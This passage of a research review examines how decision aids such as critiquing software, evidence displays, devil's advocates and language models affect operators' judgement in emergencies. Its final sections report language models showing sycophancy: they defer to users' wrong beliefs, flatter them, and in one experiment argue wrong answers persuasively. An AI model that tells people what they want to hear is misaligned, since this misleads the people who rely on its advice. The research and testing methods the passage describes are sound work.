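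A critique has to be short enough to read during the task but explain enough for the operator to judge it. It may also have to rely on incomplete information. In a study by Kuilboer and colleagues that Irandoust describes, human reviewers used the records of 87 visits to critique general practitioners' decisions. The reviewers made 90 requests for missing information, and the practitioners could answer 64% of them. The reviewers then left 74% of their comments unchanged, so an advisor can often object usefully before it has all the facts. But they changed the rest, and in an emergency the operator might already have acted on those comments.

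### Checking the search for antibodies

The best evidence for critiquing comes from hospital laboratories. Before a blood transfusion, a technologist must identify which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's blood with test cells of known types and works largely by elimination, so wrongly excluding one antibody can make the final answer wrong.

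The Antibody Identification Assistant (AIDA) checked for these mistakes while technologists worked on the screen. Irandoust lists five kinds of check. AIDA looked for wrong steps, missing steps and departures from sound procedure, such as confirming one antibody without using independent evidence to rule out the others. It also checked whether the final answer explained all the reactions and whether it was plausible to begin with. For example, the antibody anti-E very rarely occurs alone in a patient with Rh-negative blood.

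The check for unexplained reactions is the most directly relevant to wrong assessments. A technologist can dismiss one odd reaction as a weak result and another as a faulty test cell, just as a paramedic can explain away sweating and then nausea. Software that compares the finished answer with all the observations at once still counts each one that doesn't fit.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used AIDA with others who had no decision support. Across four test cases, those who used AIDA misdiagnosed much less often (p < 0.000005). In a fuller 1999 report, the researchers found that the aid eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four cases.

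That comparison shows that critiquing is better than nothing, but it is more useful to know whether critiquing is better than having the software do the work. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a 1990s article that its journal put online in 2020, reports a pilot study of this question with 32 certified technologists. Software that completed parts of the analysis on request led to 29% more errors than software that critiqued the technologists' work.

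According to Irandoust, the difference appeared in a case where the software's knowledge was inadequate. The two versions did not differ significantly when the software was competent. Technologists who had done the analysis themselves presumably still knew the evidence well enough to continue when the software failed. The sketching pilots may have benefited in the same way when the computer treated the forecast as accurate.

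It is hard to know how far this result extends beyond the laboratory. Antibody identification has settled procedures, the designers could anticipate most of the errors, and the technologists marked each step on a screen where the software could track it. A naval captain records little of his or her reasoning, so a critiquing aid in a ship's control room might receive only a label, a few queries and finally an order to fire.

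### Better judgement or just a different standard?

An advisor can change an operator's decisions without improving the operator's ability to tell situations apart. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates this ability, called sensitivity, from the threshold (or criterion), which is how much evidence a person requires before saying yes.

Suppose paramedics have to decide which patients are having a heart attack. Let H be the share of heart attacks they recognise and F the share of other patients they wrongly treat as heart attacks. Then

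sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Z is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84%, about 2 for 98%, and about −1 for 16%.

| | Heart attacks recognised | Other patients wrongly treated | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic A | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Paramedic B | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |

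The two paramedics are equally good at telling the conditions apart. Paramedic B needs less evidence to diagnose a heart attack, and so misses fewer heart attacks but raises many more false alarms. Which paramedic does better depends on how common heart attacks are among their patients and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

A reminder that a contact may be harmless only raises a captain's threshold for treating it as hostile, so it might have helped aboard the Vincennes but done harm aboard the Stark. To make both disasters less likely, an advisor has to improve the captain's ability to tell hostile contacts from harmless ones, either by providing evidence he lacks or by helping him weigh what he has.

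Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities in an online experiment with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, though some words only seemed to fit it. They received feedback on the first ten puzzles but not on the last ten. The language model GPT-4 supplied the AI's advice, which the researchers adjusted to be right 70% of the time.

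Some participants worked alone. Others received a bare recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or a recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation. Benk and Miller call this last design hypothesis-driven. It builds on Miller's 2023 proposal that the machine should help people assess possible answers instead of presenting one answer and justifying it. The Navy's for-and-against display had a similar aim.

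Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did sensitivity. The threshold did:

| Help from the AI | Threshold compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation with explanation | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation with exploration | 0.21 lower |
| Exploration only | 0.09 lower, which could be chance |

People who received a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation, which is supposed to help people check the advice. Letting people explore alternatives did not prevent the shift if a recommendation was also on the screen, so showing evidence next to a recommendation is not the same as showing evidence alone. In the groups that received a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the amount of evidence people needed also kept falling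 between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

A lower threshold is not necessarily worse, although Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias. Their participants were very cautious when working alone, with an estimated threshold of about 1.16. Someone with that threshold and an illustrative sensitivity of 1 would recognise 25% of the real themes and accept 5% of the false ones. With an explained recommendation, the same person would recognise 37% and accept 9%. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious and real and false themes equally common, the ideal threshold would be zero, and the AI would have moved people closer to it. The main concern is that the AI changed how much evidence people required without anyone having decided that it should, because in a criminal investigation or aboard a warship that requirement is a separate decision.

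The experiment also does not show that exploring evidence is better than receiving a recommendation. The reported tests compare each group with people working alone, and the gap between exploration (0.09) and a bare recommendation (0.19) is small relative to the margin of error. Sensitivity did improve most over the session in the exploration group, which would be an advantage if it held up in a longer study.

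Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation. Benk and Miller also report that participants who knew more about the task were just as prone to the shift in threshold, but these were members of the public, not trained professionals. No participant started with a wrong assessment that the AI had to correct, so the experiment offers little basis for judging how well an evidence display would do that.

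### Making the operator answer first

A simple way to get some of the benefit of critiquing is to withhold the machine's answer until operators have given their own. They then have an independent view to compare with the advice. Researchers call this and similar measures cognitive forcing, because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) brought prominence to designs that make people answer before seeing an AI's advice, request the advice or wait for it. The study compared these designs with advice that came with an explanation. With these designs, people relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they still followed it in some cases that they would have judged better alone. The designs helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard. People tended to like the more effective designs less.

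More recent evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among the people who most need protection, those who do not enjoy effortful thought.

An older military experiment had already raised doubts. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder had 18 members of the American armed forces list the plans an enemy might follow in three scenarios, with and without planning software. The software raised the quality of less experienced planners' work nearly to that of experts, but made no significant difference to the experts. In one scenario, the software's list left out every plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Only one planner made this mistake when working by hand, but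 several did when they had the software's list (Hayes and colleagues report three in one place and five in another).

Four of the five had written their own list before they saw the software's. Planners answered first in two of the experiment's three procedures, so one would expect three or four even if the order made no difference. The sample is far too small to rule out a benefit from answering first, but there is no sign of one. A missing plan may also be harder to notice than a dangerous route drawn on a map, so the result might not apply to other kinds of machine error.

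Some new designs further weaken the idea of having people answer first. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), people solving brain teasers with ChatGPT could answer alone first, but the researchers made this step optional because they wanted a nudge that was easy to avoid. Anyone who skips it has no answer of their own to compare with the machine's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a test with 214 people, some of whom, after reading the AI's plan, had to answer questions about assumptions or what might go wrong. This may make people examine the plan more carefully, but by then they can no longer form a view without it.

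Having the operator answer first also guards mainly against the machine's errors, whereas an advisor that counters expectations has to deal with the operator's. It could even make the operator's errors harder to correct, if people become reluctant to abandon an answer they have put on record. The physicians in the skin-lesion study by Wies and colleagues all answered first, and they still could not reliably tell the AI's good objections from its bad ones.

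The strongest reason to record the operator's answer may be that a critiquing aid needs it. Recording it need not take much time in an emergency, since the operator may already have entered an assessment as a label. If the aid uses a language model, the software should store the operator's answer and withhold it from the model until the model's own answer is recorded, to avoid the drift that Everett and colleagues found.

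### Which kind suits which decision

No experiment has compared all three kinds of advisor on the same task, so any ranking has to combine results from studies of pilots, laboratory technologists and people solving word puzzles.

| | Recommending aid | Critiquing aid | Evidence display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the operator's error | Works when the advice is right. Accurate icing advice cut stalls from 30% to 18% | Strongest evidence. AIDA sharply reduced misdiagnosis | Little evidence. No gain in accuracy in the puzzles of Benk and Miller |
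| Adding the machine's error | Greatest risk, especially from commands | Lower risk in the antibody study, but false challenges remain possible | Probably lower, since there is no answer to copy, but the evidence itself can be wrong |
| Time | Shortest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle | None while it stays silent, but each interruption costs some | Longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle |
| Acceptance | Pilots liked the flight-planning aids in all versions | Depends on how often it interrupts and whether it is right | Uncertain, since it leaves the user more work |

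The entries on acceptance are the weakest. The pilots Layton and colleagues studied said they would like to have the flight-planning aid at work, but they also accepted some poor routes, so their approval is weak evidence of safety. Irandoust cites a suggestion that people may tolerate criticism from a computer better than from a colleague because it stays private. That advantage would disappear in a ship's control room if the whole team could see the objection.

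Only the icing experiments put people under the relevant kind of time pressure, since the aircraft could stall while the pilot was still deciding. Neither Layton and colleagues nor Benk and Miller report a time limit. The antibody studies used laboratory cases, and the military planners worked through written scenarios, although planning in the field is usually hurried. A few experiments, such as the pathology study with its ten-second countdown, vary how long people have, but they test recommendations without comparing them to critiques or evidence displays.

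The case for critiquing in emergencies is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. A critiquing aid can check while the operator works and needs the operator's attention only when it finds a conflict, whereas an evidence display needs it every time, including the many times when the operator is right. When the Vincennes crew first labelled the airliner, they could have spared the 20 extra seconds that people spent exploring a word puzzle, but not once the reports of descent began, 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire.

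A pilot whose aircraft is already stalling has even less time, and a command may be the only advice that arrives soon enough to use. The icing figures suggest that the software should give a command only if it is right well over 80% of the time in that kind of stall, and that the pilot should be able to see at a glance when the software's confidence drops.

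## Does arguing the other side improve judgment?

Arguing against a conclusion makes people think of more objections to it, but whether this makes their conclusions more accurate is much less certain. In two Navy trials, training officers to question their own assessments improved accuracy in one of two test scenarios. People who play devil's advocate stimulate less thinking than people who sincerely disagree. A popular technique for comparing hypotheses may have made intelligence analysts less accurate. Language models can argue against any conclusion on demand, but they are persuasive enough to talk people out of right answers.

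### Gaps, conflicts and assumptions

The Navy programme that produced the for-and-against display also trained officers to question their assessments without a display. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) set out the theory behind the training in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*. They accept that experienced officers decide mainly by recognition, but argue that good officers also check the conclusions they reach that way. They call this the recognition/metacognition model, where metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking.

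When an assessment is uncertain, the officer looks for three kinds of flaw in the reasoning behind it:

| Flaw | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The evidence does not address the question that matters | The aircraft moves like a military one, but that does not show whether it will attack |
| Conflict | Some evidence supports the conclusion and some contradicts it | It is heading for the ship, but as slowly as an aircraft on routine patrol |
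| Unreliable assumption | The evidence supports the conclusion only if something else is true | It turned towards the ship, but this suggests an attack only if it was close enough to have detected the ship |

The officer can then collect more data, search memory for something relevant, or add or drop an assumption. Proficient officers tend to deal with gaps first, then conflicts, and assumptions last. This order makes sense because people often fill a gap or explain a conflict by assuming something. By the end, most of the doubt about the assessment comes from a list of assumptions, and the officer can judge how believable they are.

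Cohen and colleagues reject the more obvious approach of assigning probabilities. They argue that an officer cannot picture or plan for an aircraft that is 70% hostile. This seems too strong, since a captain can hold fire and ready his weapons because he is unsure. They argue more convincingly that averaging conflicting evidence only produces a middling number, whereas asking why it conflicts may reveal which belief is wrong.

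### An aircraft circling in the Gulf of Sidra

The training taught the theory as a cycle called STEP. The officer builds a story around the assessment, tests it against the evidence, evaluates whether it is still believable, and plans for being wrong. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an incident in the Gulf of Sidra, which Libya claimed as its own waters. An aircraft appeared on an American ship's radar at close range and headed for the ship. Its speed suggested a military plane, and it did not answer radio warnings. After two miles it began to circle.

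The ship's tactical action officer suspected an attack. The officer thought a pilot had taken off from a Libyan base, flown low, and turned straight for the ship to strike before the crew was ready. But an attacker would not stop to circle, and this aircraft was giving off no radar signals. The officer explained both problems by supposing that the pilot's radar had broken down.

That explanation was implausible, because a pilot who could not find his target was unlikely to wait in plain view. The captain then considered whether this was an American aircraft with a dead radio, flying the triangle that returning pilots used to identify themselves. The triangle was irregular, so he had to assume that the pilot was flying it badly. He decided the aircraft was probably friendly, which turned out to be right, but he kept watching it and readied his weapons in case he was wrong.

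When two stories compete, how plausible their assumptions are matters more than how many there are. The captain's story was no simpler than the officer's, since both required broken equipment. If a broken radio is about as common as a broken radar, those assumptions cancel out, and the comparison is between an attacker circling in plain view and a friendly pilot flying a sloppy triangle. Suppose one attacker in 50 would do the former and one friendly pilot in five would do the latter (invented figures). If both stories were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 10 to 1 that the aircraft is friendly.

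Officers using STEP can explain away contrary evidence, because in an ambiguous situation even the true assessment will conflict with something. But they are meant to keep all their explanations in view and judge them together. Cohen and colleagues compare each explanation to stretching a spring, which eventually snaps back. A paramedic who explains away each symptom separately never notices how implausible the explanations are becoming as a whole.

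### The crystal ball

The course also taught a way of finding hidden assumptions. Officers choose an important conclusion and imagine learning from an infallible crystal ball that it is wrong, even though all the observations are correct. They must explain how. The instructor rejects each explanation and asks for another until the officers have found a good range of ways the conclusion could be wrong.

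An officer can also reverse the exercise by imagining that a doubtful assessment is right and trying to explain the evidence against it. One air-defence officer did this when an aircraft flew towards his cruiser from the direction of Iran, low and without identifying itself, but too slowly for an attack. He asked himself how it could still be hostile. If the pilot were looking for the ship by eye, he would be flying a search pattern, not a straight line. If he already knew where it was, he would be heading directly for it. If he were searching by radar, the ship would detect the signals. That left only the possibility that he planned to fire blind, which seemed unlikely. The officer held fire and aimed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning, and its pilot switched on a transponder that identified it as friendly.

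In class, the instructor used the example of two F-4s that circled closer to an American cruiser in 1988. When trainees were told that the fighters were hostile, they suggested that the planes might be waiting for other aircraft or distracting the cruiser from them. When told that the fighters were not hostile, they suggested a radar test, a broken radio, or harassment. After about half an hour of practice, they began to look for such explanations without prompting.

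Aboard the Vincennes, this exercise might have exposed the false identification code, because anyone who had to explain the code on the assumption that the aircraft was not an F-14 might have considered that it came from another aircraft. But Cohen and colleagues say the exercise takes a few minutes, and Captain Rogers had less than four while also fighting gunboats. Software could generate the possible explanations when the crew labels an aircraft and check the ones it has data for.

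All these stories come from interviews with officers who had avoided a mistake. An officer could use the same skill to build an elaborate defence of a wrong assessment, so the technique needed a proper test.

### Two trials with officers

Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, while 20 others heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs. The second test, at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, had no control group. Its 35 officers, about half of them from the Navy, attended five two-hour sessions over two weeks, and two of the sessions were training.

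Each officer worked through one simulated air-defence scenario before the training or lecture and another after it. The researchers paused each scenario three times and asked the officers what a particular aircraft intended, what else it might intend, which evidence conflicted with a given assessment, and what they would do next. A retired naval officer who had designed the scenarios supplied the correct assessments.

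| | Newport: untrained and trained officers | Monterey: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence noticed, items per pause | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Alternative assessments generated per pause | 3.3 and 3.6, which could be chance | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Agreement with the expert in one scenario | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% |
| Agreement with the expert in the other scenario | No difference | No change |
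| Share of officers with a contingency plan for firing | 6% and 13% | Not analysed |

Averaged over both scenarios, accuracy rose by 42% at Newport and 18% at Monterey relative to the comparison figure, but in each trial the whole gain came from one scenario. At Monterey, the gain was statistically significant only at the first pause. The lack of a control group also makes it hard to separate the effect of training from that of practice, since the officers had played four more scenarios in the same simulator by the second test.

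The Newport result is stronger, but it doesn't show whether training made officers better at telling a real rescue mission from a fake one or only slower to call anything hostile. In the scenario where training helped, an approaching aircraft was either on a rescue mission or pretending to be. Untrained officers more often judged it hostile, while trained officers and the expert leaned towards offering to help with the rescue. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a matching scenario in which the rescue was a cover for an attack.

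The officers' confidence in their preferred assessment rose slightly in both trials, although both increases could be chance. These results answer the common worry that officers who learn to doubt themselves will become indecisive. At Monterey, the officers produced more arguments after the training, and the expert, who didn't know which arguments came from before or after it, rated the later ones just as good.

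The test was also easier than the same task would be at sea, because the scenario stopped while the officers wrote and the test booklet explicitly asked for conflicting evidence and alternatives. The researchers included these questions so that both groups would know what kind of answer they wanted. The results therefore show how well officers find objections when asked, not whether they would remember to look for them during a fight, though an advisor could at least prompt them to look.

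### The Army's version

A related experiment gives some evidence that the training can correct errors in both directions. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) compared 29 Army officers who received 90 minutes of similar training with eight who received none. In one class, an officer had been certain where an enemy would cross a river, and the crystal ball exercise produced nine ways he could be wrong. The officers then sorted these into ones they could dismiss, ones they could check, and ones worth a contingency plan.

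In the test, officers read about the invasion of a fictional island and rated how much they agreed with an assessment, such as that the islanders would support an American landing. They then received new information, some supporting the assessment and some contradicting it, and rated their agreement again. The trained officers did not produce significantly more or better arguments, though fewer of their statements were irrelevant (25%, compared with 39%).

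On two of eight problems, the trained officers' ratings were significantly closer to a senior expert's than the untrained officers' were. If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least two such results about 6% of the time. The result is more credible because the expert had predicted, before seeing the ratings, that one of these two problems would show the clearest benefit. But the trained and untrained officers came from different bases, and the comparison group had only eight officers.

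On one problem, untrained officers tended to keep their first view when they should have changed it. On two others, they gave too much weight to the contrary information, and trained officers did so less. Only the first difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, training reduced both errors, and an advisor should aim to do the same, because training that simply encouraged doubt would have made the overreaction worse.

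### Does the objector have to mean it?

In the crystal ball exercise, people come up with their own objections. Many organisations instead appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred view whatever he or she believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Participants decided how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people, though the researchers had written them all. Two of these people agreed with the participant on a low amount. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high amount, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate gave the same arguments, but the devil's advocate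 mostly prompted participants to think of more reasons for their existing view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured how many solutions people came up with and how good they were, and varied whether people knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent did better than every version of devil's advocacy.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. A simpler explanation is that sincere disagreement is evidence, because it shows that someone looked at the same facts and reached a different conclusion, whereas an appointed devil's advocate would have objected anyway. If so, people are right to give the role-player less weight, just as they would be right to ignore an advisor that objects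 to everything.

If software has assessed the data independently, its objection carries information, just as a sincere colleague's does. However, Nemeth's participants were responding to people, so her results may not apply to software. Her experiments also cannot show whether sincere dissent makes decisions more accurate, because there is no right amount of compensation to compare the participants' decisions with.

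### Comparing hypotheses in a table

Intelligence agencies have promoted a more structured method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations in a table, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Official handbooks in the United States and Britain include it, and many in the intelligence community believe it reduces confirmation bias.

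The experimental evidence is discouraging. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts who used it skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and more prone to error. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, also found that analysts trained in the technique gave less coherent and perhaps less accurate probabilities. These two papers appear to analyse the same experiment, so they should count as one result. A separate study by Whitesmith (2019) found no reduction in confirmation bias.

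One reason may be that the table leaves out how common each explanation was to begin with, and analysts who used the technique were less likely to take these base rates into account. In the earlier example, jaw ache lowered the odds of a panic attack from 9:1 to 4.5:1, because it was twice as common in heart attacks. A paramedic who looks only at how well the jaw ache fits each explanation would put the odds at 2:1 in favour of a heart attack. An ECG may be worth doing either way, but the paramedic would be wrong about which is more likely.

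A table also lists the evidence one item at a time, which makes it easy to count related symptoms as if they were independent. An evidence display for emergencies would therefore need to show how common each explanation is and group symptoms that usually occur together.

### Language models as devil's advocates

People make poor devil's advocates, partly because the job is unpleasant. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for views they do not hold and that constant opposition strains a team. A language model avoids both problems.

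In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a language model that played devil's advocate in groups predicting risks with the help of an AI's recommendations. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the devil's advocate led groups to examine the information more carefully without derailing the discussion, and could improve their decisions under the right conditions. One such condition seems to have been arguing against the AI's recommendation, which helped groups judge when to rely on it. This is a remedy for automation bias, but it may not correct a group's own mistaken idea.

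Later systems have argued against the group's own opinion. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) used a model that identified the applicant a group preferred and argued for a rival in at most 75 words. The researchers told it not to invent facts or mention what type of intervention it was making. That omission might make the objection seem more sincere, but operators who use an advisor every day would soon notice that it opposes whatever they prefer, so its lasting value would have to come from the facts it brings up.

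The effect on decisions may also be small. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said that an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another saw little point in the extra mental effort if the outcome would be the same. That objection would be even stronger under time pressure, such as in an ambulance.

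A more promising idea is to have the software pass on a real person's disagreement. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a chat system that lets someone in the minority privately send a counterargument to the model, which includes it in its own contribution without revealing the source. Aboard the Vincennes, such software could have added the rising altitude to the officer's warning that the aircraft might be an airliner. Anonymity would be a drawback, though, because a captain needs to know whether an objection comes from someone who has been watching the aircraft.

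### Showing people both sides

The two experiments by Recchia and colleagues are more informative because their questions had correct answers. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language with help from a language model that was right 75% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were less swayed by its opinion, which multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3 on average, compared with about 5 for the other participants. This helped when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other participants, but that difference could be due to chance. Accepting the model's answer every time would have scored 75%.

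Reading both sides made people more sceptical, but not good enough at deciding when to be sceptical. They also took about seven minutes per question.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw the model's answer to each question, and half also received a list of points to research to check it. After searching online for about 20 minutes, those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Suggesting a check is only useful if the check can settle the question. A web search often can't, although a test such as an ECG sometimes can.

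A small study, *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026), is more positive. Its system breaks a language model's reasoning into parts, such as its assumptions and the likely consequences. For each claim, it finds passages in a document that support or contradict it. It switches off assumptions that the document contradicts, but the user can switch them back on. Thirteen people each used the system for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another. Raters who did not know which system a person had used preferred the written justifications produced with Criticality.

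A better justification does not always mean a better decision, and the study provides little evidence about emergencies, since users worked through long reports at their own pace. The earlier interviews may be more useful. Of five professionals who regularly make business decisions, four wanted the system to suggest a concrete next step and one wanted questions that made them think. None wanted provocations, which they found confrontational and vague.

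### When the machine argues too well

An advisor that argues effectively can talk an operator out of a right assessment as well as a wrong one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. The AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, including former world champions.

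The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell them apart, and the share of false claims they heard had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

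When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it, but no more persuasive. Short messages therefore reduce the danger but do not remove it. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again months later, but a captain deciding whether to fire would have acted long before then.

Questions of policy opinion have no correct answer, so these conversations could not show whether people would give up a correct one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered each question, then spent up to five minutes discussing it with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some models always argued for the right answer,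 and others always argued for a wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Participants apparently had not learned from the arguments alone which model to believe. True answers had an advantage over false ones when participants were initially confident, which is somewhat reassuring for operators who are sure of a correct assessment. But the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion was flattery, which gives an operator no information about the situation.

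Many operators, including paramedics, are closer to the group without feedback. They can't learn how often the advisor's objections were right, so each objection must include something they can check. "Jaw ache and sweating not explained by panic, ECG now" is less persuasive than 294 words on heart disease in women, but it prompts a tracing the paramedic can read without relying on the advisor.

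## Do language models tell operators what they already believe?

Language models often tell operators what they already believe. In recent tests, models adopted a user's wrong view in under 1% to more than half of cases, depending on the model, the question and who seemed to be speaking. They generally defer more to doctors than to patients, so a professional operator may get a less independent answer than a member of the public. Developers have reduced the problem through training, but models that resist users' mistakes also tend to resist good evidence. Withholding the operator's view from the model looks more dependable than training, although the operator's choice of facts and words can still reveal it.

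### Where the agreement comes from

Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, rewarding the answers people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues made this argument in 2023 in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, they found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task and thought training was the likely cause.

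OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, agree with users so much that many found it absurd. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to *OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback when adjusting the model's personality. Such feedback records whether users liked an answer rather than whether it was right, which they often can't judge.

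Language models may repeat a user's wrong belief for reasons other than pleasing the reader. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The wrong belief shifted the answers by about as much in both cases. The models also adopted wrong claims that the prompt attributed to experts, reference works or a lookup tool, more often than they adopted the user's own.

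Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a distortion of a useful ability. A model must be able to revise its answer when it receives new information, but a sycophantic model gives too much weight to the user's bare assertion. This doesn't rule out training as a cause. A model that learned to agree because agreement earned high ratings might keep agreeing even when there is no one to please.

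The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot will probably say yes whether you ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. They cite research by Leung and Urminsky in which people searching online typed phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", without noticing that the narrower wording determined what they found.

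A paramedic might type, "Woman, 58, recently widowed, breathing fast, fingers tingling. How do I calm her down?" The question implies a panic attack without stating it, and an advisor that simply answers will reinforce that assumption.

### Flattery and deference are different problems

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), the best-known recent study of sycophancy, is about how models respond to people's conduct. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

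In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. When participants discussed their own real conflicts in a live chat, the affirming model increased their conviction that they were right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to make amends by about 10%. Participants also trusted the affirming models more and were more eager to use them again, which is another reason not to judge an advisor by its users' approval.

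Deference on facts is more dangerous to an operator than flattery, and either can occur without the other. Cheng and colleagues describe a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user but contradicts their statement. Conversely, if a paramedic mistook a heart attack for a panic attack, an advisor could defer to that diagnosis without praising the paramedic.

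Compliments and deference may need different remedies. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism inside a model produces both. A developer who removed the compliments might end up with an advisor that sounds more independent but defers as much as before.

### The flip test

A flip test gives a model the same evidence with opposite opinions from the user and counts how often its answer changes. For the paramedic's patient, a tester would enter the same six observations twice, once with "I think this is a panic attack" and once with "I think this is a heart attack". An advisor that judged only the observations would give the same diagnosis both times. The flip rate is

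cases in which the answer changes ÷ cases tested

Models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the tester also has to rerun each version unchanged to see how often the answer varies on its own. A common variant of the test compares the model's answer when the user gives no opinion with its answer after the user suggests something incorrect.

Counting flips misses smaller shifts. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of a heart attack at 95% when it sees only the observations and at 70% when the paramedic also suggests a panic attack. Its leading diagnosis is still a heart attack, but the odds have fallen from 19 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and the paramedic may now decide that the ECG can wait. Shapira and colleagues therefore also measure the change in log-odds, the logarithm of these odds.

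Neither measure establishes how far the answer should have moved. A paramedic can see the patient, so the paramedic's opinion may reflect something that the typed observations leave out. *BASIL* (2025) separately measures how far a model's probabilities move when the prompt includes the user's belief and whether the move takes them further from the answer that Bayes' rule would give. This method requires known probabilities, which emergencies rarely provide. A simpler safeguard is to report accuracy next to the flip rate, because an advisor that always diagnosed panic would never flip, even when that diagnosis was wrong.

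How often models give in also depends on when the user states an opinion. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models. When a user challenged a correct medical answer with a false claim, the models gave in 7.0% of the time. When the claim came with the original question, they gave the matching wrong answer 2.5% of the time. An earlier study, SycEval, had found the opposite pattern.

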